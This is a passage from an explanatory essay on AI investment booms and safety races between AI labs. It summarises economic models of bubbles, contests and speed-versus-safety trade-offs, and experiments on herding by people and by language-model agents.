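The model uses a standard measure of valuation called Tobin's q, which is the market value of installed capital divided by what it would cost to replace. If a data centre costs $10 billion to build and investors value it at $12 billion, q is 1.2. Companies build more when q is higher, according to the rule

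growth rate of capital = ψ log q − δ

Here log is the natural logarithm, ψ measures how strongly construction responds to valuations, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Caballero's illustrative example uses ψ = 0.4 and δ = 5%, which are not meant to match the actual economy. With these values, capital stays constant when q is about 1.13, grows by 2.3% a year when q is 1.2, and grows by 11% a year when q is 1.5.

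Optimism enters through a gap between the return that investors perceive and the one they get:

perceived return = actual return + x

If capital actually returns 2% a year and x is five percentage points, investors value it as though it returned 7%. Their belief raises q and speeds up construction, but it produces no extra output, so the additional five points never arrive. Investors notice this and gradually revise x downwards. After t years it has fallen to

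x = x₀ ÷ (1 + h₀t)

where x₀ is the initial belief and h₀ is the initial speed of learning. (This h₀ has nothing to do with the chance of a crash in Abreu and Brunnermeier's formula.) The investors are not necessarily foolish. They may have made a reasonable estimate of an unfamiliar technology's returns and been unlucky.

#### Two steady states

The economy can settle in either of two steady states, in which companies build just enough capital to replace what wears out. In the numerical example, the low state has 1.15 units of capital and companies do not yet use AI. The high state has 1.53 units, a third more, and companies use AI up to a limit set by things such as data and power. The value of q is 1.13 in both, so a higher valuation can only be temporary.

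In most models, each extra unit of capital earns less than the one before, and the economy has only one steady state. Caballero's model has two steady states because of how AI affects wages, profits and saving. AI capital does work that people used to do, and companies add conventional capital alongside it, so over a certain range additional capital earns as much as the capital already there. More of the economy's income also goes to the owners of capital, who want to save more as they get richer and so accept a lower return.

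When companies start using AI, each unit of capital pays 0.0890 a year, but owners require 0.0904 to keep holding it. By the time AI use reaches its limit, owners are richer and require only 0.0868. Beyond that limit, returns on extra capital diminish again until the economy reaches the high state. At the threshold between the two states, 1.28 units of capital, capital pays what owners require. Above this threshold, the high state can sustain itself.

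Caballero proves that, under certain conditions on how prices and capital move, no price path that rational investors would sustain leads from a state with low capital to one with high capital. Capital owners would accept a lower return if they were richer, but they become that rich only after the capital exists. Temporary over-optimism can move the economy past the threshold between the two states because it leads investors to pay for the capital before it is worth the price.

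#### Late and early corrections

The minimum optimism needed is small (0.29 percentage points of extra perceived return in the numerical example) and falls towards zero as companies install AI capital. But the optimism must last long enough for capital to grow by 11%, from the low state to the threshold. That would take nearly five years if q stayed at 1.2, and about one year if it stayed at 1.5.

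Caballero compares two economies whose investors start by mistakenly expecting the same five extra percentage points of return. In one, investors learn slowly (h₀ = 0.05) and still expect four extra points after five years. Capital crosses the threshold while valuations are high. When investors abandon their mistaken belief, q falls, but owners now find it worthwhile to keep the larger capital stock and expand it until it reaches the high state.

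In the other economy, investors learn quickly (h₀ = 1) and believe in only 0.8 of a point after five years. That would still be enough to keep the high state within reach, but it raises valuations so little that capital grows too slowly to reach the threshold before the belief ends. The price then drops at once, and companies no longer replace everything that wears out. The data centres already built remain for a while, but capital gradually shrinks back to the low state.

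Investors bear most of the cost of the boom. They consume less while they pay for construction, earn less than they expected, and lose money when prices correct. Interest rates rise during the boom, but they are lower in the high state than in the low state, at about 2.6% compared with 3.0%. Wages never fall below their starting level, even if the boom fails. In the high state they are about 3.5% higher, but workers' share of total income falls from 67% to 62%. The result for wages depends on companies adding enough conventional capital for people to work with.

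The timing of a crash may matter more to a capability race than whether one happens, because an early crash would eventually reduce the computing capacity available to labs, while a late one could leave most of it in place. Caballero's model gives a reason why AI progress could continue, as Leicht expects, after payoff expectations collapse.

The weak point is the assumption in Caballero's example that 5% of AI capital wears out each year, whereas a chip with a useful life of five years loses roughly 20%. At that rate, with every other number unchanged, replacing worn-out capital would cost 0.33 per unit a year, far more than the 0.0890 each unit earns, and the high state would disappear. A fair recalculation would also have to raise what chips earn and allow for buildings and power lines, which last much longer. Still, the boom will leave a lasting legacy only if somebody keeps buying new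 chips after the crash, and they will do so only if AI earns enough to pay for them.

### Whether the boom needs copying

These booms can all occur without investors inferring what others know from their decisions to invest. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models investors who do make this inference. They have different pieces of information about how productive a new technology is, and each watches how much others invest. A boom and bust occurs when the technology is unproductive but investors' initial information is too optimistic. Many of them invest, and others take this as further evidence that the technology is good.

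| Model | What investors believe | Why they invest or hold on | Does it need copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pástor and Veronesi | Everyone shares one prior, which is right on average | Good news about profits | No |
| Abreu and Brunnermeier | Optimists share a mistake, and informed investors discover it at different times | The informed hope to sell before the crash | No |
| DeMarzo and colleagues | Investors may know that the technology is overpriced | They fear being poorer than their peers | They match their peers, but not to learn from them |
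| Caballero | Everyone shares one prior, which proves too optimistic | They perceive a higher return than they get | No |
| Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel | Investors have separate information that is too optimistic at first | High investment looks like good news | Yes |

In both models, the boom begins with an error that many investors share. In Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's model, copying makes that error bigger. If investors could not see how much others were investing, they would lose the evidence that misleads them, and the herd could not form. Caballero's investors would behave exactly as before, because they learn from a signal about AI's returns that does not depend on how much anyone invests.

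Caballero assumes that investors share a belief from the first day, so his model can show the effects of that belief but not how they came to share it. They could all have read the same misleading benchmark results or copied a few famous funds, and the model would work the same way as long as the size of x and the speed of learning were the same.

The origin of the belief would probably affect how quickly investors learn. In Caballero's model, they learn faster when they are less certain of their initial belief. A rational cascade leaves people only modestly confident, so their boom could easily end before companies had built enough capital. Optimism that comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly is less reasonable but more likely to last until the capital can sustain itself.

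## Models of races between AI firms

The investors in the bubble models care about how much a new technology will earn, but an AI company also has to care about who will earn it. That concern alone can make companies spend too much and move too fast, even if every one of them judges AI correctly and none copies another. Economists analyse this rivalry with models of contests, some of which deal only with money while others add the danger that a hurried company will build something unsafe.

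### A contest for one prize

In the simplest contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that accounts for $20 billion of an industry's $80 billion wins with probability 25%, and every firm pays whether it wins or not. Each firm keeps spending until another dollar would raise its expected winnings by only a dollar:

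V × (X − x) ÷ X² = 1

Here V is what the firm thinks the prize is worth, x is its own spending and X is everybody's. Adding up this condition over n firms gives total spending:

X = (n − 1) ÷ (sum of 1/V over all firms)

If four firms all correctly value the prize at $100 billion, together they spend three quarters of that, or $75 billion. Each pays $18.75 billion for a one-in-four chance of winning, so it gains $6.25 billion on average. Every firm is behaving sensibly, but most of the money is wasted, because one of them would have won the same prize if they had all spent a tenth as much.

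Now suppose that some of the firms think the prize is worth $150 billion, and that each firm knows what the others believe. Spending, in billions of dollars, becomes:

| Firms that overvalue the prize | Spending by each of them | Spending by each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8 | 75 |
| One | 37.2 | 14.9 | 81.8 |
| Two | 36.0 | 9.0 | 90 |
| Three | 33.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Four | 28.1 | – | 112.5 |

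If one of the four firms overestimates the prize, it doubles its own spending, but the total rises by only about $7 billion because its rivals spend less. If all four make the same mistake, none of them cuts back, and the total rises by $37.5 billion, more than four times the effect of one firm's error. The firms then spend more in total than the prize is actually worth.

When only one of the four firms is optimistic, it wins 45% of the time and gains $8.3 billion on average. This is more than it would have gained with a correct belief, so it won't become more realistic in response to losses. When all four firms are optimistic, each loses about $3 billion on average.

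Correlated beliefs raise spending only when firms share an optimistic view of the prize. If two firms value the prize at $150 billion and two at $50 billion, the pessimists stay out and the optimists spend a total of $75 billion, the same as four firms that knew its true value. If all four valued it at $50 billion, they would spend only $37.5 billion. Sharing a mistaken belief therefore makes spending more extreme in the direction of the mistake.

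### Over-investment in the AI build-out

*The AI investment race*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in July 2026, presents a fuller contest model, in which firms compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. Their spending builds capacity that has some value to society. But a firm that invests more also lowers its rivals' chances, and it has no reason to take their loss into account. Together the firms therefore invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify.

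The paper uses company accounts and disclosed deals to set the model's parameters, and puts investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, a baseline it calls conservative. The ratio rises to about three when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract little extra business. In that case, a new data centre probably takes most of its revenue from existing ones. These figures illustrate how much over-investment a contest of this kind would produce, and do not measure how much of today's spending is excessive.

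The model also links the race to a later bust. Firms rush to invest because starting early gives them an advantage, and many borrow to do so. If revenue disappoints, they have to sell specialised AI hardware when few others want it, so its price collapses, and the more they have borrowed, the larger their losses. Circular financing can spread one firm's failure to its suppliers and investors. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* applies the same kind of model to the whole sector and calculates the total payoff minus the cost of investment. This surplus shrinks as competition pushes spending up, and could turn negative in a scenario where AI is half as productive as expected and some of the financing disappears.

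In this model, the contest between firms causes over-investment, so firms can over-invest without overrating AI. They do have to believe that a few winners will dominate the market, and the BIS suggests that this belief may partly drive actual spending. The belief could be wrong, because if customers can easily switch to whichever AI model is best that month, being first is worth much less than the companies think.

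### Trading safety for speed

Companies can also compete by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) contains one of the earliest formal models of this. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

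Suppose at first that the teams do not know anyone's skill, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

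or, if that exceeds 1, the teams take every precaution. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because cutting corners helps less when skill decides most races.

The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1, so that skill can make twice as much difference as safety and the teams are as hostile as the model allows:

| Teams | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
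|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that can see a close rival takes more risks to stay ahead. By contrast, a little public information can break an information cascade. Publishing every lab's capabilities might therefore stop herding but make the race more dangerous.

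*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

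It can be rational for a firm to race to build AGI even if it expects to lose money by winning. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost every firm $100 billion, and otherwise earns the winner $50 billion. Winning is worth −$25 billion on average, but a firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI expects to lose $50 billion, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the profit. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

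This could explain why some executives invest billions in technology that they warn could cause a catastrophe. An investor who took such spending as a sign of optimism and copied it would be herding on a belief the executives do not hold.

In the model, extra resources always bring AGI closer. They raise the risk when there are many competitors but can lower it when there are few, because each firm then has enough to improve safety too. Restricting access to computing could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms.

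### Whether rivals can slow down together

Companies in these models choose only once how much safety to give up, but real companies can watch one another and change course, which gives them a chance to cooperate. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' maximum speed of 1. A catastrophe would permanently end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. The firms can race at full speed or they can pace, which broadly means waiting for safety to catch up and then advancing with it.

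Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress increases its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress reduces that profit. A firm that speeds up from g to 1 adds (1 − g) × α to its profit growth. If its rival speeds up too, each adds only (1 − g) × (α − β). The outcome depends on how these two gains compare with the effective hazard, which summarizes how dangerous it is to race.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two numbers are 1 and 0.5. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is worth the risk to both firms, and they cannot sustain a joint slowdown. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no firm gains by departing on its own.)

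When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, one firm has a small lead, and its rival never slows down. The leader's payoff per unit of its initial profit is 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races. The leader therefore races, even though slowing down would lower its payoff by only about 1.5%.

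In this middle range, correlated beliefs can drive a race even if neither firm is mistaken or copying the other. Each firm expects the other to race, so it races too, and both expectations prove correct. Evidence about AI's abilities or profits might not change their minds, but a credible reason to expect the rival to hold back could, because each firm would then do better by holding back too.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't slow firms down at all. The risk of catastrophe appears in every firm's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when firms deploy. Fudenberg and Koh get a different result because, in their model, a leader that pauses reduces the danger, and a rival that wants to survive may respond by pausing too. How much a real lab that fears catastrophe slows down probably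 depends on whether it thinks its own restraint would make any difference.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If rivals see a model only when a firm deploys it, the firm can build a lead in private before anyone reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay before deployment is short enough, provided the hazard stays below the upper cutoff however far the firms get ahead of safety. Transparency helps here because firms can respond to what they see. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite for teams that choose their precautions once, since these teams can use information to decide how much risk to take but not to enforce an agreement.

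### When labs build similar systems

A lab can also endanger people by releasing a finished model before testing it properly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that can each deploy now or spend a period on beta testing, which is an imperfect test of whether their system is safe. Deploying now reveals for certain whether the system is safe, and the firm can then withdraw an unsafe one, but by then it may have done serious harm. A firm that deploys before its rival gets a larger share of the market.

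Premature deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more similar. Suppose each system has an 80% chance of being safe. If the systems have nothing in common, both are safe with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If they are so alike that they share every flaw, both are safe with probability 80%. A head start helps a firm mainly when both systems are safe, because the firm then has a working rival to take customers from. This case is more likely when the systems are similar, so firms are more tempted to skip testing.

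Similarity can also delay deployment. If two systems share every flaw, each firm can learn whether its own is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. When beta tests are unreliable, both firms may wait for the other to go first, even though they would make more money in total if both deployed at once. As the chance that the technology is unsafe increases, the firms in the model go from deploying too early to waiting too long. When the risk is very high, neither firm deploys early, and competition makes no difference.

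Choi and colleagues describe one type of race as driven by "fear of missing out": a firm would wait if it expected its rival to wait, but deploys early if it expects its rival to deploy. The firms deploy early to protect their market share. Despite the name, this is a strategic response rather than herding, because the firms learn nothing from each other's decision to deploy.

Herding could still contribute by making the systems similar. Labs that copy one another's training methods are likely to end up with the same weaknesses. In this model, they would then be under more pressure to release early, leaving less time for safety work, even if each lab estimated the risks correctly.

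### How much a common rule might change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and coordination. In its model, three labs develop AI through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each advance, but it also prolongs the risk from dangerous models that already exist.

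A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk over the period, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects how much the labs prefer earlier profits. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's values, the expression equals 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, 0.0025 is enough, because the labs then count all the danger they create instead of a third of it, and no lab gains a lead by hurrying.

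| Scenario | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

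These numbers are illustrative, especially the comparison between 18 and 69 months. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing into research. The speed of the race is therefore an input to the model, which calculates how far a common rule would slow it. The 69-month figure depends on labs cutting capability research to almost nothing for years. If the rule can delay labs by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe is still 47%.

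The contest's share of the extra risk is also uncertain. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but only 39% if the labs have already been made to count all the danger from their own research. The average is about 65%, and it falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If that probability is below about 12%, labs would put more than half their computing into research even without a contest, because the danger would be too small to outweigh their preference for earlier profits.

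One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If a single lab adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment to caution can lead rivals to slow down. Gan's result suggests that this response may be too small to rely on and depends on the size of the prize.

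In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The Accord does not limit speed, so in Gan's model it leaves the incentive to race intact. Audits could still help if they made labs put more into safety. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, although the labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. With a 25% safety share under a common rule, the risk is 4%. The model does not measure how well the Accord's audits would detect problems, so it may underestimate their benefit.

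Publishing research could work as well as a common rule if every lab released its findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would be fully exposed to the danger its research added to. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, which restores some of the advantage of speed. Their publications also reach foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out. Publishing research reveals much more than publishing test scores, which show a lab how close its rivals are but don't help it catch up.

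### What shared mistakes could add

All of these models can produce a race without herding. The firms can estimate the risks and rewards correctly, learn nothing about AI from their rivals' choices, and still go faster than they would if they decided together. But a shared mistake could make such a race much faster, and Gan's calculations give an idea of how much.

If the commercial prize is worth only as much as the business each lab will keep whether or not it wins, labs that know this put 8% of their computing into capability research, take about 29 months and run a 49% risk of catastrophe. If they all believe the prize is three times as large, they behave like the racing labs in the table, taking 18 months and running a 75% risk. Overestimating the prize would therefore remove 11 months of the time available for safety research, even if the labs were right about what AI can do and how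 dangerous it is. This is the clearest way in these models that inflated payoff expectations shorten the time for safety research, though the size of the effect depends on the same illustrative assumptions.

Firms could also share a mistaken belief about danger. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh, suppose the true hazard is 1.2, but both firms believe it is 0.4 because they have read the same reassuring evaluations. They will race, although permanent racing would not be an equilibrium if they knew the true hazard. An equally large error in the other direction could make them slow down when the hazard is low.

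A leading lab may also take more risk if it overestimates its rivals. When everyone's skill is public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8 and causes a disaster 20% of the time. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.3, it chooses 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. An industry-wide belief that the race is close could therefore be dangerous even if one lab is far ahead.

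*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is the best choice whatever one's opponents do. It argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, correcting beliefs about the prize would slow the race, but the correction would have to reach most competitors. In the simple contest with four optimistic firms, if one learns the prize's true value, it drops out, but the other three still spend $100 billion.

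## Experiments with people and with AI agents

In an experiment, researchers decide what each participant knows and whose choices each one sees, whereas someone watching companies invest at the same time can't see what each company knew. Economists have tested the theory of cascades this way since the 1990s, and two researchers have more recently tested a small AI race. Others have given the same kinds of tasks to language models, which people increasingly consult before making decisions.

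### Guessing in sequence

In the standard cascade experiment, the researcher randomly picks one of two urns that hold different mixtures of coloured balls. Each participant privately sees one ball from the chosen urn, then publicly guesses which urn it came from, knowing all the earlier guesses. A correct guess earns money. Anderson and Holt (1997) ran this experiment with groups of six in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where early guesses made them possible. But participants whose own ball contradicted a cascade guessed against the cascade more than a quarter of the time.

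A sequence of six guesses is too short to show how long a cascade lasts. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues had students at Caltech and UCLA guess in sequences of 20 or 40. They paid the students $1 for a correct guess and 10 cents for a wrong one. In theory, almost every sequence should have fallen into a cascade and stayed there. Only 8 of the 116 longer sequences did. In the rest, cascades kept breaking and forming again.

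Most of these breaks were informative, since 84% of the people who broke a cascade had seen a ball that contradicted it. When a wrong cascade broke, a correct one replaced it 21% of the time. When a correct cascade broke, a wrong one replaced it less than 6% of the time.

Cascades lasted longer when the private information was better. In one extra session, where each ball indicated the correct urn 75% of the time, 28 of 30 sequences stayed in a single cascade for all 20 guesses. People may follow most persistently when they have good reason to trust those ahead of them, as they might with a leading lab or a successful fund. The formula in Goeree and colleagues' paper also predicts that fewer of these cascades would be wrong, about 13% compared with 40% for the least informative balls in the study.

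Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this type. Players would have earned more by going against their own signal whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right, but the average player did so only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. In the earlier example of a cascade, Cleo's bad signal had a 57% chance of being wrong. The average player in her place would have trusted it and declined to invest, and later investors could have learned from her choice. When following others was the better choice, players' reluctance to do so left them with 53% of the possible payoff, barely more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

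The exact threshold is uncertain because Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, showed that Weizsäcker's method can detect irrationality where there is none. The method estimates probabilities that the players had been told. But Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, also found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained students' choices better than Bayes' rule did. If AI investors behave like these students, a pure information cascade should be less stable than the theory implies, and a boom that lasts for years probably has some other cause.

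Professional traders were reluctant to follow others too. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets: An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals*, Cipriani and Guarino (2008) gave 32 of them private signals that were right 70% of the time and let them trade an asset whose price moved with each trade. The experiment used Avery and Zemsky's model, in which herding is profitable only if the dealer is unsure whether an event has affected the asset's value. When everyone knew that an event had occurred, the professionals herded in about 5% of decisions. When the dealer was unsure, herding was the profitable choice in 39.5% of decisions, but the professionals herded in only 6%. They more often stayed out of the market regardless of their signal, in 16.5% of decisions.

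### Counting the same evidence twice

People make a different mistake when several reports share a source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate a hidden number from four random signals scattered around it. One group saw all four signals. The other saw one signal and three reports, each the average of that signal and one of the remaining three. Participants in this second group could undo the averaging with simple arithmetic.

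In one round of a follow-up with 96 people, the first group saw the signals 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. The second group saw 810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5. The last three numbers are each the average of 810 and one of the other signals, so anyone who simply averaged all four would give 810 too much weight and answer 442. The median answer was 75 in the first group and 208.5 in the second.

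The main experiment had 47 people in each group and ten rounds. Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0, for someone who fully corrected for the shared source, to 1, for someone who ignored it. The median score was 0.68 in the group with a shared source and 0.05 in the group without one. Participants did not improve over the ten rounds, and tripling the pay hardly changed the result. The statistical model that best divided participants into two types put about 17% of them close to the correct answer and the other 83% at a typical score of 0.79.

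Most people could do the arithmetic but did not see that they needed to. In a simpler version of the task, the median score fell to zero. Enke and Zimmermann also found that drawing attention to the original signals strongly affected beliefs. The mistake persisted when people traded with others in an experimental asset market, where the median score was 0.69 and the repeated information led to predictable price bubbles and crashes.

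These results make double counting a more plausible source of inflated expectations than rational cascades. An investor can easily read about the same few AI announcements in a dozen articles and analysts' notes, and she would have to trace each piece back to its source to avoid counting an announcement more than once. But double counting would deepen pessimism after a bad report as easily as it increases optimism after a good one.

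### A race for £2

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests how people trade safety for speed in a two-player race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more.

Participants played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved her forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved her one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won £2, and tied players split it. Each Unsafe choice also earned a few pence more than a Safe one, but a winner who had made any Unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned in the race.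 The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group, multiplied by the share of her choices that were Unsafe.

In a race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn £1.18 each. If they always chose Unsafe, they would still tie, but the risk of a setback would change their average earnings to:

| Maximum risk | Average earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|
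| 10% | £1.22 |
| 60% | £0.54 |
| 90% | £0.14 |

A player who chooses Unsafe just once beats a rival who always plays Safe, which makes Unsafe tempting. Even in the 90% group, that player would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and would earn £1.99 on average.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. The comparison planned in advance, between the 60% and 90% groups, showed no difference. Players' general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so its higher rate may partly reflect who took part.

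#### Matching a rival or catching up

In the main regressions, the best predictor of a player's choice was her rival's previous choice. If the rival had chosen Unsafe, the odds that she would do the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% to 70% of the time.

Being behind was a weaker predictor, despite the paper's title. Each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again.

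The rival's influence also looks smaller in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by only about a third, and the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Players who take risks because they are behind are responding to the competition. Those who match a rival's risks may be doing the same, but they may also be retaliating or guessing that their rival has understood the game better. They aren't learning from their rival how dangerous Unsafe is, because the rules give the exact risk and the screen displays it. The evidence therefore fits a strategic response better than an information cascade, though it does not show that fear of losing is the motive. Matching can also be good play, since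 starting with Safe and then copying the rival's last move was the only equilibrium among the four simple strategies the researchers modelled when the maximum risk was 90%.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people take more risks than they would have alone. Players' risky choices also endangered only themselves, whereas a catastrophe in the AI race models would harm everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han add that their regressions do not establish cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

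### Language models as traders and critics

Hansen and Lee, both at the Federal Reserve, repeated Cipriani and Guarino's trading experiment, using four language models released in 2024 and early 2025. The table gives the percentage of each type of decision, including results from a version that gave the models extra guidance on maximising profit.

| Traders | Dealer knows there is news? | Followed own signal | Herded | Herding would have paid |
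|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | Yes | 45.7% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Professionals | No | 50.9% | 6.2% | 39.5% |
| Language models | Yes | 61.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language models | No | 97.4% | 0% | 36.6% |
| Language models with guidance | No | 18.7% | 47.4% | 81.5% |

Without guidance, the models never herded, even when it would have been profitable. Their written explanations suggest that they mostly ignored what other traders had done. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its signal's accuracy to value the asset, at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. With the earlier trades included, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought in either case.

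With guidance, the models herded in almost half their decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 in the experiment's currency. Hansen and Lee expect financial firms to adapt their models in a similar way, so the absence of herding in the basic version is weak evidence about how real trading systems would behave. The models weren't perfectly logical either. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the models followed the signal in 51% of decisions, down from 99%.

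Language models herded much more in a task about taste. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment on 13 models, with 168,480 simulated agents. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents did not see other agents' choices. Others saw how many recommendations each song already had, and half of these agents saw the most popular songs first.

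Hashemi and colleagues measured how far popularity moved the results away from independent judgement:

divergence = sum over songs of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations when agents see the counts, and q is its share when they do not. For two equally appealing songs, the divergence is 0.02 if they end up with 60% and 40% of the recommendations, and 0.19 if they end up with 80% and 20%.

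The average divergence among the models was about nine times the human level when songs appeared in random order, and four times when the most popular came first. The human figures come from Music Lab, an earlier experiment in which people downloaded songs by unknown bands. People's choices moved back towards independent judgement in 15 of Music Lab's 16 separate groups, but the models showed no consistent correction of this kind. The comparison is rough because people listened to music while the agents read lyrics, and nobody rewarded the agents for accuracy.

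More capable models herded less in this experiment. When the most popular songs appeared first, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged from it more than eight times as much. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the opposite pattern. They passed 5,760 invented credit applications along chains of four agents, each with a different role. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while large ones agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none.

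Agreement alone does not show copying, because four copies of one model may independently reach the same decision on an application. Changing the order of the agents provides better evidence of influence. It moved one large model's approval rate by at least 14 percentage points, even though the applications and roles stayed the same. Bajaj and colleagues used open models from 2024, while Hashemi and colleagues included several newer ones, so the result from Hashemi and colleagues is probably a better guide to current systems, at least for simple choices. It is unclear whether this also holds for harder work.

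### When everyone asks the same model

Analysts who consult the same model can make the same mistake without seeing one another's work. Hansen and Lee distinguish this from herding because nobody ignores private information to follow a crowd. It is closer to everyone reading the same public evidence, with the model as the source.

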